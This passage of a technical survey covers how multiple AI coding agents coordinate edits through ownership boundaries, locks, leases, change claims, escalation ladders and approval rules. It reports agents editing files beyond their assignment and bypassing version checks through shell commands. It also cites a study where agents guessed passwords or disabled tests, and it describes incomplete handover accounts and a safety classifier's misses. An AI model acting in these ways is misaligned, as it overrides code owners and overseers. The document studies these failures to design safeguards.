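| Expected edits left out | 62 | 34 |
| Serious defects | 52 | 26 |
| Tasks with all required tests | 11 | 26 |
| Fully acceptable changes | 9 | 18 |

In the pilot, both unneeded edits and unfinished work fell, whereas the written rules in the trial of CODE-KIT reduced unneeded edits but left more work unfinished. The required role may explain the pilot's result, since it specifies what the agent must not forget, but the pilot didn't test the roles separately.

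The boundary also helped the agent find the right files, which could explain much of the gain. Eun and colleagues therefore examined the 21 tasks where both runs changed at least one of the same files. On those tasks, unneeded edits fell from 29 to 9 and fully acceptable changes rose from 7 to 11. On the other 19 tasks, where the runs had no edited file in common, acceptable changes rose from 2 to 7, by subtraction. So more than half of the additional acceptable changes came from tasks where better search is a likely explanation. The drop in unneeded edits came mainly from the 21 tasks with a common file, so it's more plausible that the roles themselves made the agent more restrained there.

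The evidence is limited to one repository and one agent. Each condition was run only once, so chance could have noticeably affected the results. A language model assessed the changes against a fixed list and a person then corrected its assessment, but nobody ran the repository's full tests. The boundaries were only advice in the agent's instructions, and nothing blocked edits outside them. Even with that advice, 22 of the 40 changes were not fully acceptable.

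A boundary can also be wrong. In some failed runs, it was too narrow or left out a file the task needed. Eun and colleagues don't know how much error in a boundary an agent can tolerate, and suggest testing this by removing required files from good boundaries or adding irrelevant ones. They also leave open whether an agent that believes its boundary is wrong should obey it anyway, ask a person or another agent to extend it, or extend it on its own and record the reason.

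Whether an agent should be able to extend its own boundary may depend on who owns the file it needs. If the payments agent needs a second file in payments, it could reasonably extend the boundary and leave a note for its own team. But if it could do the same for `accounts/balance.py`, the boundary would not protect the accounts team whenever the agent was convinced it was right. The accounts team would also be unprotected if the agent that sets the boundary marked the file as editable without checking who owns it.

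### Owners in a machine-readable plan

*CodeTeam* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes ownership part of the plan for new software. Several agents each draft a design from a written description. A program discards designs with missing owners, references to files that don't exist or circular dependencies, and another agent selects one of the remaining designs. The selected design becomes a contract that gives each file a purpose, public functions, dependencies and exactly one agent as its owner.

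The owners then write their own files and can't add any that the contract doesn't list. For each file they depend on, they see only a short description of its interface, which the system updates when the file's owner changes the interface. When a test fails, a testing agent identifies the file probably at fault and assigns the repair to that file's owner. It involves the owners of dependent files only if the fault affects something they share, such as a public interface.

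Using a contract to decide which agent should fix a failure is a useful alternative to reactive repair, because the agent that notices the failure doesn't automatically fix it. For example, if the contract specified that `get_balance` returns euros, the testing agent would probably send the failing payments test to the accounts agent, which has information about the rounding errors. If the contract didn't specify a unit, the testing agent would have to guess whether the accounts code or the payments code was wrong.

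To test which parts of CodeTeam matter, the researchers changed one part at a time and scored how closely the resulting repositories resembled the originals in folders, files and code outlines. The complete system scored 55.90 points. The score fell by 3.88 when agents worked from a direct plan without the contract, and by 2.08 when the system stopped updating the interface descriptions. Assigning files in rotation instead of as planned made no clear difference (a drop of 0.58, with an interval that includes zero).

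Every file still had exactly one owner under the rotation, so the last result concerns which agent owned a file, not whether files need owners. Dropping the contract removed interfaces, dependencies and ownership together, so that test doesn't isolate the effect of ownership either. CodeTeam therefore gives some support to machine-readable contracts but doesn't estimate what ownership contributes.

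On a second benchmark with 104 tasks, CodeTeam's programs passed 48.2% of the tests on average, and none of its 520 attempts passed them all. A single agent with about the same computing time passed 45.8%. All of these systems used the same fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, so stronger models might do better. CodeTeam starts from an empty folder, where an agent can assign owners freely, but the teams in the subscription company already own their modules and have made decisions that might not be in any plan.

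### One writer and many advisers

Another way to stop agents from undoing one another's edits is to let only one of them write. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, argues for this from experience at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Every edit involves unstated decisions about style, unusual cases and the structure of the code, and agents that write in parallel often decide differently. Yan therefore recommends that one agent make all the edits for a task ("writes stay single-threaded") while other agents contribute advice.

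Cognition has tried two kinds of adviser for the agent that writes the code. A reviewing agent that starts without the writer's conversation finds an average of two bugs in each of Devin's pull requests, about 58% of them severe. The writer can also consult a second model when it gets stuck, which worked well when both models were strong. These figures come from the vendor, and Yan doesn't compare the arrangement with parallel writers on the same tasks. ParallACT offers independent support for using a single writer. On its contradictory instances, one Opus agent given both requests did far better than two agents that worked in parallel, unaware of each other.

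With a single writer, the switch to cents could go smoothly. One agent would change `get_balance`, then payments, then reports, and an adviser that had searched the code could point out that reports needed changing. But if each team owns its module, two of these edits still cross ownership boundaries. The single-writer rule prevents agents from clashing but doesn't give the owners a say in changes to their modules.

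Allowing only one agent to write limits parallel work. If writing takes up a share $s$ of the total time, and advisers could do everything else instantly, the work would go at most $1/s$ times as fast. With $s = 0.6$, the limit is about 1.7 times, however many advisers the company adds. One writer for a whole repository is not feasible at Anthropic's scale, because 30,000 merges a day would leave it less than three seconds for each.

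Limiting a single task to one writer may add little time. When Xue and colleagues had Opus 4.8 build libraries, three workers under AECP took 775 seconds on average, about 11% less than the 868 seconds a single agent took. In another run, the leader could choose the number of workers and assigned one to 39 of 104 tasks. Those tasks took 46% less time than with three workers, and their scores didn't fall.

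Cognition itself doesn't apply the rule to large projects. On these, a managing Devin divides the work, starts other Devins on the parts and combines their results. Yan reports that managers tend to give overly detailed instructions, and that agents wrongly assume the others know what they know. By default, the agents also don't send the manager messages to pass on to the rest of the team. An agent that discovered the new unit in accounts might therefore never tell the one working on reports.

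A workable compromise is to allow one writer per module instead of one per repository. This is strong ownership with an agent as the owner, and it lets agents work in parallel wherever their changes don't depend on one another. It works poorly when a change has to alter several modules together. If the modules' owners agreed, one agent could write in all of them during the task, but the other agents would need to know about the arrangement before they started writing in those modules.

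## Claiming code before writing to it

An agent that is about to write in a module can warn the others with a claim, a recorded statement of what it intends to change. A claim differs from ownership mainly in how long it lasts. The accounts team owns its module whether or not anyone is working on it, but if the payments agent claims `accounts/balance.py` for an hour, the other agents stay out of the file only for that hour. A text file can list owners because they rarely change, but a program has to keep track of claims, which can change by the minute.

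### Locks, leases and optimistic control

Suppose the accounts team has two agents working on `accounts/balance.py`. Agent A switches `get_balance` from euros to cents, while agent B writes a new function that adds a late fee of €5 to the balance. Both start from version 7 of the file. A saves its change as version 8. B then undoes the switch to cents by saving its own copy of the whole file, which still has the old `get_balance`.

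A lock lets only one agent write to a file until that agent releases it. A lease is a lock that expires after a set time unless the agent renews it. Under optimistic control, agents don't reserve files. When an agent tries to write, it states which version of the file it read, and a program refuses the write if the file has changed since then.

| Step | Lock | Lease | Optimistic control |
|---|---|---|---|
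| 1 | A takes the lock and reads version 7 | A takes lease no. 41 and reads version 7 | A reads version 7 |
| 2 | B asks for the lock and waits | B asks for a lease and waits | B reads version 7 |
| 3 | A writes version 8 and releases the lock | A hangs, and its lease expires | A writes, stating version 7, and the file becomes version 8 |
| 4 | B takes the lock and reads version 8 | B takes lease no. 42, reads version 7 and writes version 8 | B tries to write, stating version 7, and the program refuses |
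| 5 | B writes version 9 | A resumes and tries to write under no. 41, and the program refuses | B reads version 8, revises its change and writes version 9 |

With either the lock or optimistic control, B reads version 8 before its final write, so it can see that the fee should now be 500 cents. The lease numbers prevent A from overwriting B's work if A resumes after its lease has expired. Optimistic control avoids waiting when clashes are rare, but an agent whose write fails has to redo part of its work, which uses more tokens.

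### Agents that forget their locks

Lin's January 2026 post *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes Cursor's first attempts to run many agents on one project. The agents had equal status and used a shared file to see what the others were doing, claim tasks and update their progress. A lock was meant to stop two agents from claiming the same task, but agents held it too long or failed to release it. Some crashed while holding it, tried to take it when they already had it, or changed the file without it. Even when the locking worked, 20 agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

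In his later post, Lin puts the figure at one to three agents, and adds that more prompting didn't help because the agents didn't understand what holding the lock meant. A program that took and released the lock for them could have prevented the forgotten locks, but the agents might still have had to wait. If each agent needs a single lock for a share $s$ of its working time, the group can do at most the work of $1/s$ agents. If nothing else slowed the agents down, a limit of two or three means $s$ was between a third and a half, which is a lot for updating a list of tasks.

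Cursor then tried optimistic concurrency control, which Lin found simpler and more robust. But the agents made small, safe changes and avoided hard problems. Lin attributes this to the lack of hierarchy, so a better lock would probably not have solved it. Cursor moved to planning agents that assign tasks to workers, and it accepts that workers sometimes edit the same file. The posts don't include counts of lock failures. The models were from around the time of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so newer ones may handle locks better.

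### Checking everything an agent has read

In STORM, a system that *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* introduced in May 2026, a program applies optimistic control for the agents. A manager agent divides the work among "engineer" agents, assigns them different files, reviews the results and commits them. The engineers share one directory and edit files through STORM, which numbers each file's versions and records which version each agent has read. If $S$ is the set of files an agent has read, STORM accepts a write only if

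$$v_{\text{read}}(g) = v_{\text{current}}(g) \quad \text{for every file } g \in S.$$

STORM's check is stricter than one that covers only the file the agent wants to change. Suppose the payments agent reads `accounts/balance.py` while `get_balance` still returns euros, then works on `payments/charge.py`. If the accounts agent switches `get_balance` to cents before the payments agent writes its change, STORM refuses the write to `payments/charge.py` and lists the outdated file. The payments agent can then learn about the new unit before any test fails. After a refusal, STORM briefly reserves the target file for the refused agent, so that two agents can't keep invalidating each other's writes.

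Engineers also have to put a comment above each block they change, giving their name and the purpose of the change. The table shows STORM's scores with four engineers on Commit0-Lite and two on PaperBench. Scores are averages per repository or paper, out of 100.

| Model | Commit0-Lite, single agent | Commit0-Lite, worktrees | Commit0-Lite, STORM | PaperBench, single agent | PaperBench, worktrees | PaperBench, STORM |
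|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4 | 63.8 | 82.5 | 68.7 | 72.7 | 74.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3 | 57.4 | 70.5 | 47.7 | 51.6 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2 | 44.0 | 63.2 | 62.9 | 55.8 | 66.5 |

STORM beat worktrees in all six comparisons, but a single agent beat STORM on Commit0-Lite with Qwen and DeepSeek. If every test counts equally, which gives large repositories more weight, STORM leads on Commit0-Lite with all three models.

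The comments mattered at least as much as the version checks. Without the comments, Sonnet's score on Commit0-Lite fell from 82.5 to 70.9, which removed more than half of STORM's lead over worktrees. This fits Mediratta and colleagues' finding that agents often undid each other's edits when they could see the edits but not the request behind them.

The engineers' instructions also tell them not to repair someone else's file when it makes a test fail, but to report the failure to the manager and move on. Yet in nearly all of the failed runs, STORM had accepted writes outside an engineer's assigned files, because it checks whether an agent's information is current, not whether the file is part of its task. Nobody recorded whether failing tests prompted these writes, or how common they were in successful runs. An engineer can also bypass the check by editing a file with a shell command, and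 STORM detects such an edit only afterwards.

### Declaring a change in advance

STORM can refuse a write only after the agent has prepared it. Two systems from July 2026, Claim Plane and ATM, compare the agents' plans before that point.

In *Claim Plane*, each agent submits a change intent that lists its task, the commit it starts from, what it will read or change, what it depends on, and when the claim expires. Naming the commit ensures that a range such as "lines 20 to 40" refers to the same lines for every agent. The intent divides planned changes into committed scope, which the agent expects to edit and reserves immediately, and contingent scope, which it may need to edit but doesn't reserve.

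A program then compares the intent with every other active intent. It can let two agents work at the same time, restrict them to separate parts of a file, make one wait, or send a plan back.

Suppose the payments agent has committed to `payments/` and listed all of `accounts/` as contingent. Halfway through its task, it decides that it has to edit `accounts/balance.py`:

1. The program intercepts the write and finds that the contingent scope covers the file.
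2. It drafts a new version of the intent that moves only this file, or the relevant part of it, into the committed scope. The rest of `accounts/` stays unreserved.
3. It compares the new version with every intent active at that moment.
4. If there is no clash, the new intent takes effect and the write goes ahead. If the accounts agent is already changing the same code, the program refuses the write and leaves the old intent in force.

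If the payments agent had not listed `accounts/` at all, Claim Plane would block the write. If the accounts agent changes something the payments agent has declared as a dependency, Claim Plane marks the payments agent's work, and any work that builds on it, as outdated until the agents revise their intents.

The evaluation covers only six pairs of features from CooperBench, three of which the benchmark labels as conflicting. An agent using DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the code:

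| Set-up | Pairs solved | Pairs that had to run one after the other |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel, without claims | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Claims, with all planned scope committed | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Claims, with committed and contingent scope | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Always one after the other | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

With contingent scope, agents extended their claims seven times during a task, and the program admitted every extension. It stopped two runs because an agent tried to edit something it had not declared. The set-up with all scope committed ran every pair in sequence, as the last set-up did, but solved two more. Chance or the extra planning could explain that difference, so the gap between three solved pairs and two does not prove anything. Each set-up ran only once, and the benchmark's solutions helped the agents locate the right code. *Claim Plane* presents the results only as a check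 that the mechanism works, and announces a larger study with 30 pairs.

Huang (2026), in *ATM*, describes a system that compares units smaller than a file, such as a function or a single record in a data file. Agents submit the writes they intend to make. One program, the broker, decides what may happen, and another, the steward, makes the approved changes to the shared files. In the subscription company, the broker's main decisions could look like this:

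| Decision | Typical reason | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Run together | The changes are in different files and share no declared dependency | One agent edits refunds, another the layout of a report |
| Combine | The changes are in separate parts of the same file | One agent edits `get_balance`, another adds an unrelated function below it |
| Wait | One change relies on code that the other alters | The payments agent builds on `get_balance` while the accounts agent changes its unit |
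| Block | Both agents want to change the same unit | Two agents rewrite `get_balance` |

When the broker blocks a write, it keeps the agent's plan and any finished code, so the agent may be able to resubmit them later. Just before writing, the steward checks that the file is still the version the broker approved. In one recorded case, the broker had cleared two changes to run together, and only a check at the time of writing stopped them.

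ATM made the expected decision in all 42 comparisons on AdmissionBench, the project's own set of 20 test scenarios. A separate analysis of the same scenarios found two results in which ATM allowed unsafe writes and four in which it made agents wait unnecessarily. The perfect score shows that ATM follows its rules on these scenarios, but those rules may suit other codebases less well.

Huang also reports on an outside project that used ATM for 37 tasks over three weeks. ATM refused two proposals that went beyond their tasks, and checks after writing found three further errors. Once, competing requests for locks held up ten tasks until the system recovered. The project ended with no unrecovered errors in its decisions about writes, but there was no comparison group.

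In ATM's speed test, the broker made 95% of its decisions in under 0.03 milliseconds, and the steward applied 95% of its writes within about 0.3 seconds. Those times are negligible next to an agent's working time, so the main delay is the time agents spend waiting for one another. The results can't show which of these systems is best, because Huang did not run ATM and STORM on the same tasks, and Claim Plane's evaluation used a different benchmark.

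### A record of claims inside Git

*Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) presents grite, a system that stores claims and other coordination records in the Git repository. Each entry in its log records which agent did what and when. The system computes each entry's identifier from its content, which makes tampering detectable, and agents can also sign entries cryptographically. Agents share the log through Git's ordinary fetch and push commands and need no central server. An agent claims a task by taking a lease, but other agents can ignore it.

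Sarkar compared three set-ups. With 32 agents, the results were as follows:

| Set-up | Completed work that repeated a finished task | Overwritten entries in task records | Different tasks finished per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 78% | 410 | 2.33 |
| Leases only | 64% | 138 | 3.84 |
| Leases and a shared record of finished tasks | 0% | 48 | 8.00 |

Leases alone did little to prevent repeated work, because an agent could take a task after another agent had finished it and released the lease. Agents learned from the shared record which tasks they could skip.

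However, the agents were simple scripts, not language models, and the tasks were abstract units with no code. The overwritten entries were fields such as a task's status, so they don't show how often agents would overwrite one another's code. In the third set-up, the script skipped every task the record listed as finished, so the fall to 0% follows almost directly from the design. Cursor's agents, which did use language models, sometimes ignored even a simple lock.

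The log could still help with oversight, because it records events that never appear in a pull request. In another run, Sarkar found that repeated refusals shut an agent out in 128 cases when the agents had only leases, and in 12 when they also had the shared record. An agent that never gets a lease may never open a pull request. If an agent abandons its work because another agent has finished the same task, the pull requests show only the other agent's version. If the accounts team saw in such a log that four agents had tried to claim `accounts/balance.py` in a week, it could ask what they all needed from the file.

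### What claims cost

Claims can create a deadlock. Suppose one agent has claimed the accounts module and now needs payments, while another has claimed payments and now needs accounts. If each waits for the other to finish, neither will. Agents can avoid this by claiming everything they need at the start, or by always claiming modules in the same order, but both are difficult when an agent discovers mid-task that it needs another module. Claim Plane rejects plans whose declared dependencies form a circle. It also refuses a conflicting claim instead of making the agent wait, but both agents could still be stuck with half-finished changes until one gives up its claim.

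Leases limit how long a crashed agent can block the others, but somebody has to choose their length. A ten-minute lease is too short for an agent that runs tests for 40 minutes, unless a program renews it. If the program renews the lease for as long as the agent is running, an agent stuck in a loop can hold its claim indefinitely. A queue can also make some agents wait unfairly long, even when every lease ends on time. Huang acknowledges there is no proof that every waiting change in ATM eventually gets its turn.

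Agents that claim too much make others wait needlessly. In Claim Plane's evaluation, the planning model listed many places an agent might need, and when all of them counted as committed, every pair had to run in sequence. Smaller claims help, but only if the work can be divided. When STORM's maximum went from four engineers to eight, the share of first-round tasks that had files in common with another task rose from 21.7% to 35.1%.

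Claiming different files can also give false assurance that agents' changes fit together. Suppose the accounts agent claims `accounts/balance.py` to switch `get_balance` to cents, and the payments agent claims `payments/charge.py` to add instalments. If the program compares only the files they plan to edit, it admits both claims despite the semantic conflict, and customers pay a hundred times too much. Claim Plane or ATM could detect the problem if the payments agent declares that it relies on `get_balance`, and STORM could detect it if the agent has read `accounts/balance.py`. None of them would warn the reports team if no agent was working on reports. Such dependencies are common. With four engineers, 91.4% of STORM's tasks covered a single file, but half of the tasks showed signs of depending on other code.

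### A claim is not consent

Suppose the accounts agent has changed `get_balance` to return cents, merged the change and released its claim. The payments agent now claims `accounts/balance.py` to make the function return euros again. Claim Plane finds no conflict because no other agent is working on the file. STORM accepts the write because the agent has read the latest version, and grite adds the claim to its log. None of the three stops the payments agent from reversing the accounts team's decision without asking.

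The claim could even delay a fix by the module's owner, the accounts team. If the accounts agent notices the edit and tries to restore cents, it has to wait until the payments agent releases the file.

Huang's system, ATM, comes closer to protecting owners. It can record who owns each unit of code, and every task lists the files the agent may change. If `accounts/balance.py` isn't on the payments agent's list, ATM blocks the edit. But if the payments team writes its own agent's list, it can include the file. None of ATM's checks before a write requires the accounts team's approval.

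A claim is nevertheless a good occasion to ask for consent, because the agent hasn't written anything yet and loses little if the owner says no. The program that compares claims could use the `consent_needed` function from the ownership rules, provided that each claim lists the interface contracts it will change as well as the files:

```python
def decide(claim, writer, active_claims):
    if any(clash(claim, other) for other in active_claims):
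        return "wait"
    if consent_needed(claim, writer) - claim.approved_by:
        return "ask the owners"
    return "write"
```

None of the four systems combines the two checks in this way. With both in place, the payments agent would have to ask the accounts team before switching back to euros, even if nobody else was editing the file. The reports team would also have heard about the switch to cents before any agent changed the code, not just before the merge.

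## When an agent should hand a change to the owner or a person

A program can stop the payments agent from editing the accounts module until the accounts team agrees. The agent then needs instructions on whom to ask, what to send and how long to wait. It also needs something useful to do if nobody answers, or it may look for a way around the block.

### A ladder from the agent's own code to a person

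The steps below are a proposal for handling failures that start in another module. They combine parts of several systems, and the time limits are suggestions. Before the first step, the agent should rerun the failing test on the latest version, since the fault may have been temporary or another agent may already have fixed it.

| Step | When the agent takes it | What it sends | Time limit | If nobody answers |
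|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Adapt its own code | The other team clearly intended its change, and a fix inside the agent's own module is enough | A notice to the owner, naming the failure and any other callers | None, since the agent doesn't wait | The fix stands and the notice stays open |
| 2. Report to the owner's agent | The agent can't tell whether the other team intended the change | The failure and one question | 15 minutes | Step 3 if the agent can write a repair, otherwise step 5 |
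| 3. Offer a patch | The owner's agent confirms a fault or hasn't answered | A repair that the agent has tested in its own copy | 1 hour | The patch stays unmerged, and the agent goes to step 5 |
| 4. Ask an arbiter | The owner refuses, and the agent can't adapt its own code | Both sides' tests, reasons and proposed edits | 4 hours | Nobody may change the disputed code, and the question goes to step 5 |
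| 5. Ask a person | The edit falls under a fixed rule, or an earlier step has failed | A short question with the full record attached | One working day, or minutes if customers are affected | Nothing merges, and the agent works on something else |

A lack of reply doesn't count as approval at any step. The agent can complete the first step without an answer only because it is editing its own team's code. At every later step, its change stays out of the main version until someone with authority over the code replies. The test runner should also attach the open report to the failing test, so that other agents wait for the same answer instead of starting their own repairs.

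Nobody has tested the ladder as a whole, and the evidence for its steps is uneven. Agents often miss or ignore one another's messages, so a report to the owner's agent should count as delivered only when that agent answers. Google's developers routinely sent owners finished, tested changes, but people reviewed those changes. The evidence for the arbiter is a demonstration, and only handing over to a person has been tested in a controlled experiment.

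*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 102 repair tasks with planted faults, such as a read-only source folder. With the most serious faults, agents could not make progress without outside help. On average, they had seen enough to know this after 7.5 steps but made another 39 tool calls, and 34% of the runs continued to the 80-step limit. When the researchers gave agents a tool for handing the problem to a person and instructions for using it, that share fell to 6.7%. The share of runs in which an agent then tried something unsafe, such as guessing a password or disabling a test, fell from 3.9% to 0.7%.

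The payments agent, by contrast, can edit the accounts module to make its own test pass, so it may never see a reason to stop. A company would do better to block the edit first and then offer the hand-over as the next step than to hope the agent chooses it.

The tool also made a few agents give up too soon. In ten runs, nine of them with GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent handed over an empty patch although the fault would have cleared after two failed attempts. Qwen3-Coder-30B, by contrast, used the tool in only a fifth of the runs where it should have. In a separate test, a program that recognised the pattern of failures and reminded this model of its options raised the model's hand-over rate from 16.3% to 42.5%.

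### When a question is worth the wait

Asking about every edit would waste time, so the agent needs a rule for choosing. Let $p$ be the chance that an edit is wrong or unwanted, $L$ the cost if it is, $d$ the share of bad edits that the owner would catch, and $c$ the cost of waiting, including the owner's time. If the agent writes at once, the expected loss is $pL$. If it asks first, the loss is $p(1-d)L + c$, because the owner misses some bad edits and everybody pays for the wait. Asking is the better choice when

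$$p \times L \times d > c.$$

Suppose the payments agent is about to change a function in accounts that other modules call. With $p = 0.05$, $L$ = €2,000, $d = 0.8$ and $c$ = €10, the agent asks, because the question saves €80 on average and costs €10. If the change only corrects the wording of an error message, $p$ might be 0.01 and $L$ €50. Asking would then save €0.40 on average, less than the €10 it costs, so the agent makes the change and notifies the owner.

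It may do so only if the accounts team has agreed to such edits in advance. Even a low-stakes edit to somebody else's module needs consent, and the rule only helps an owner decide which edits to agree to beforehand. The accounts team should also set $L$, $d$ and $c$ for its own module, because the payments team would be weighing its own delay against damage that falls mostly on others.

### Why an agent's own estimate can mislead

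The result is sensitive to $p$. In the first example, the agent should ask whenever $p$ is above 0.625%. An agent that estimated $p$ at 0.5% would start writing without asking, because it would calculate an expected cost of €8 for doing so and €10 for asking.

Agents can easily misjudge $p$ because it combines the risk that an edit doesn't work with the risk that the owner doesn't want it. Tests give some evidence about the first risk but little about the second. For example, the payments tests pass after a change back to euros, so the agent might put $p$ close to zero even though the accounts team would almost certainly refuse the change.

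Agents also misjudge who owns what. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists typical mistakes, such as an agent treating a shared resource as its own test copy. In one incident, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's.

Even an agent that estimates $p$ correctly on average will be too optimistic about the edits it makes without asking, because those have the lowest estimates and some of them are low only by mistake. A company can get a better figure from its records. If owners have judged 120 earlier repairs of the same kind and refused six, 5% is a reasonable starting point. The company should also send owners a random sample of the repairs that fall below the threshold, since otherwise it won't learn how many of those they would have refused.

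Another model can make the judgement. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides whether to allow risky actions. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. In Anthropic's tests, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and allowed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action, which suggests that consent is also hard for a second model to judge.

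This classifier also wouldn't protect the accounts team. Edits to files inside the project folder skip it, because people can review them later through version control. Payments and accounts are in the same repository, so the edit to `accounts/balance.py` would go ahead unchecked.

Some changes should therefore go to the owner whatever the estimate:

- changes to an interface contract that other modules rely on
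- changes to a test that belongs to another team
- changes to payment or permission logic, database migrations, and writes to live customer data
- changes to CI settings, CODEOWNERS or the agent's own permissions
- deletions that Git can't undo
- edits that bring back code the owner has recently replaced

The last rule is for cases like `get_balance`. A program can compare an edit with the file's history and block it if it restores lines that the accounts team removed within, say, the past month. This check would miss an edit that switches back to euros with different code, so it can't replace the rule on interface contracts.

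Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, describe a company where only people handle payment and permission logic, migrations and writes to live data. Many developers would probably welcome such rules. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check in when instructions were ambiguous.

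### What a hand-over has to contain

The owner should be able to decide without repeating the agent's investigation. At a minimum, that takes the failing test, the version on which the agent ran it, the suspected cause and the proposed edit. For `get_balance`, the payments agent could send this:

```
To:               accounts team
Failing test:     payments/test_charge.py
                  expected 1250, got 125000
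Version tested:   8c41f0e (the test passed on 27ab9d3)
Suspected cause:  get_balance now returns cents
Question:         Will it keep returning cents?
Proposed edit:    If yes, remove "* 100" in payments/charge.py
                  If no, accounts restores euros
Other callers:    reports/unpaid.py prints the result as euros
Done so far:      First edit passes all payments tests
                  Nothing merged, reports not tested
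Needed to resume: A yes or no from accounts
```

Agents often don't fully report what they have already done when they hand over a task. Chen and colleagues gave 3,149 handover tickets written by agents to GPT-5.6 Terra, which rated 74% sufficient for the recipient to act on. Nearly all described the obstacle and the help needed, but 36% gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress and what it had verified. A separate field for this might fix much of the problem, although the researchers didn't test one. A program should list the other callers on the ticket, because an agent working on refunds has little reason to search for them.

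The version matters because the code may change while the owner is reviewing the request. Pang and colleagues built a system to address this problem at MewDesign, which sells an AI design tool. Five automated processes plan changes, write them, review them, release them to a test environment and update the records afterwards. Instead of messaging the others, each process reads the current state of the work from GitHub, acts within fixed limits, records its result and evidence there, and stops.

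Under MewDesign's rule, a person's approval covers one action on one exact version of the code and works only once. If the code changes, the approval and the test results lapse, even within the same pull request. The process also stops if evidence is missing. If the subscription company's accounts team approved a one-line patch and the payments agent then added a second line, the team would have to approve the patch again.

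Pang and colleagues examined 50 records from 26 issues and pull requests, all created within three days in July 2026. Five pull requests reached the step where the system ties a test release to an exact version. Three of them went on to the test environment, where a separate check confirmed that the right version was running, and two stopped before the merge. In one case, a new commit invalidated an earlier approval. About an hour later, the reviewing process rejected the available CI results because they were still for an older version of the code.

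The strictness delayed the same piece of work by two hours. A person approved the plan but added some words to the required phrase, so the system didn't accept the approval, and work couldn't begin until an exact one arrived.

The study is useful mainly as an example of a design. It has no comparison group, doesn't measure how much time people spent, and includes only one episode in which outdated evidence stopped a change. The system's main designer also carried out the audit. The automation posts through a person's GitHub account, so the name on a record doesn't reliably show whether a person wrote it. Teams that hand changes to one another would need separate accounts for people and agents, or an agent's message could be mistaken for the owner's consent.

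### When the two sides disagree

A good hand-over clears up a misunderstanding, but the accounts and payments teams may still want different units. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) proposes a protocol for agents whose principals have no authority over one another. Each agent announces which files it plans to change. If two plans overlap, a coordinating program sends both agents a report with the type and severity of the conflict. Each agent marks the report as seen, accepted or disputed.

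An agent can escalate an unresolved dispute to an arbiter. The program enforces who may decide, so an agent can't appoint itself arbiter and approve its own change. If the time limit passes without a decision, the program freezes the disputed files and rejects any new change to them.

Freezing code is fair only if nobody has edited it yet. The protocol has two modes. In the first, agents edit the code and report the change afterwards. If the payments agent had already restored euros in this mode, a freeze would keep its edit in place and prevent the owner from changing it. In the second, an agent proposes a change and waits for permission. Agents should use the second mode for another team's code.

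Qian and colleagues demonstrated the protocol with two Claude agents on a small web application with deliberate faults. One agent, acting as a security engineer, planned to correct how logins expire. The other planned to remove duplicated login code, and their plans overlapped in two files. When asked separately, both agents answered that the security fix should go first. The second agent then tried to save a change based on the old files. The program rejected the change, and the agent redid its work on the new version.

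This dispute was easy to settle because both agents used the same kind of model, one change was urgent while the other could wait, and no real owner stood to lose anything. One success is also weak evidence of how often the method works, since even a method that settles only one dispute in twenty will sometimes succeed in a single demonstration. In another demonstration, two agents did dispute a conflict and a third Claude agent decided it, but that is also a single case.

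The researchers also report that three agents reviewed a pull request in 27 seconds with the protocol and 132 seconds without it. They ran this comparison only once. The agents worked in parallel with the protocol but one after another without it, which probably explains much of the difference.

Like the systems for claims, MPAC compares only active plans, so it would miss the dispute over `get_balance` once the accounts agent had finished. To catch it, the accounts team would have to be a party to every plan that touches its module.

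Suppose the accounts team wants amounts in cents and the payments team wants them in euros. An arbiter can first check whether both can have what they want, for example through a second function. If they can't, the arbiter can follow the written interface contract. An AI arbiter could probably handle both steps. But if the contract doesn't specify a unit, a person with authority over both teams should decide what the software does.

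Agents from two companies have no such person above them, so their principals need to name an arbiter before a dispute arises. They should also agree on which version stands until the arbiter decides. The last version both sides accepted is a sensible choice, because neither side then gains by dragging out the dispute.

Tests create a subtler conflict. Suppose the accounts team owns `get_balance`, the reports team owns a test that requires it to return euros, and neither team may edit the other's code. If the contract specifies euros, the accounts team needs the reports team's consent to change the unit. If the contract doesn't specify a unit, a full veto would let any team block changes to another team's code by writing a test for its current behaviour. A possible compromise, also untried, is to give the reports team two weeks' notice to adapt, after which the arbiter may retire the test.

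### Fifty hours of questions a day

If agents escalated 1% of 30,000 daily changes and each took a person ten minutes, the company would spend 50 hours a day on them, which is full-time work for more than six people. Whether that is too much depends partly on who handles the changes. Spread evenly over 1,000 engineers, the work would take three minutes each per day, but a central team of ten would need five hours each.

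At present, agents seldom ask for clarification. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed the collection of sessions from which Lim and Neo drew their audits. The collection had grown to almost 18,000 sessions by September. Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and objected to its work after about 46% of prompts.

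In an earlier study by Anthropic, by contrast, the agent paused to ask more often than people interrupted it, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. The difference surprised Baumann and colleagues, and it may come from the people in the two samples. In both studies, agents worked with their own users. How often an agent asks the owner of another module a question is still unknown.

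More questions help only if people read them, but in Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one kind of agent action, such as running a risky command or reading secret files, without looking closely. The share was similar among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) and other developers (67%). It was higher among those who knew of security or privacy problems with agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%), and this association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

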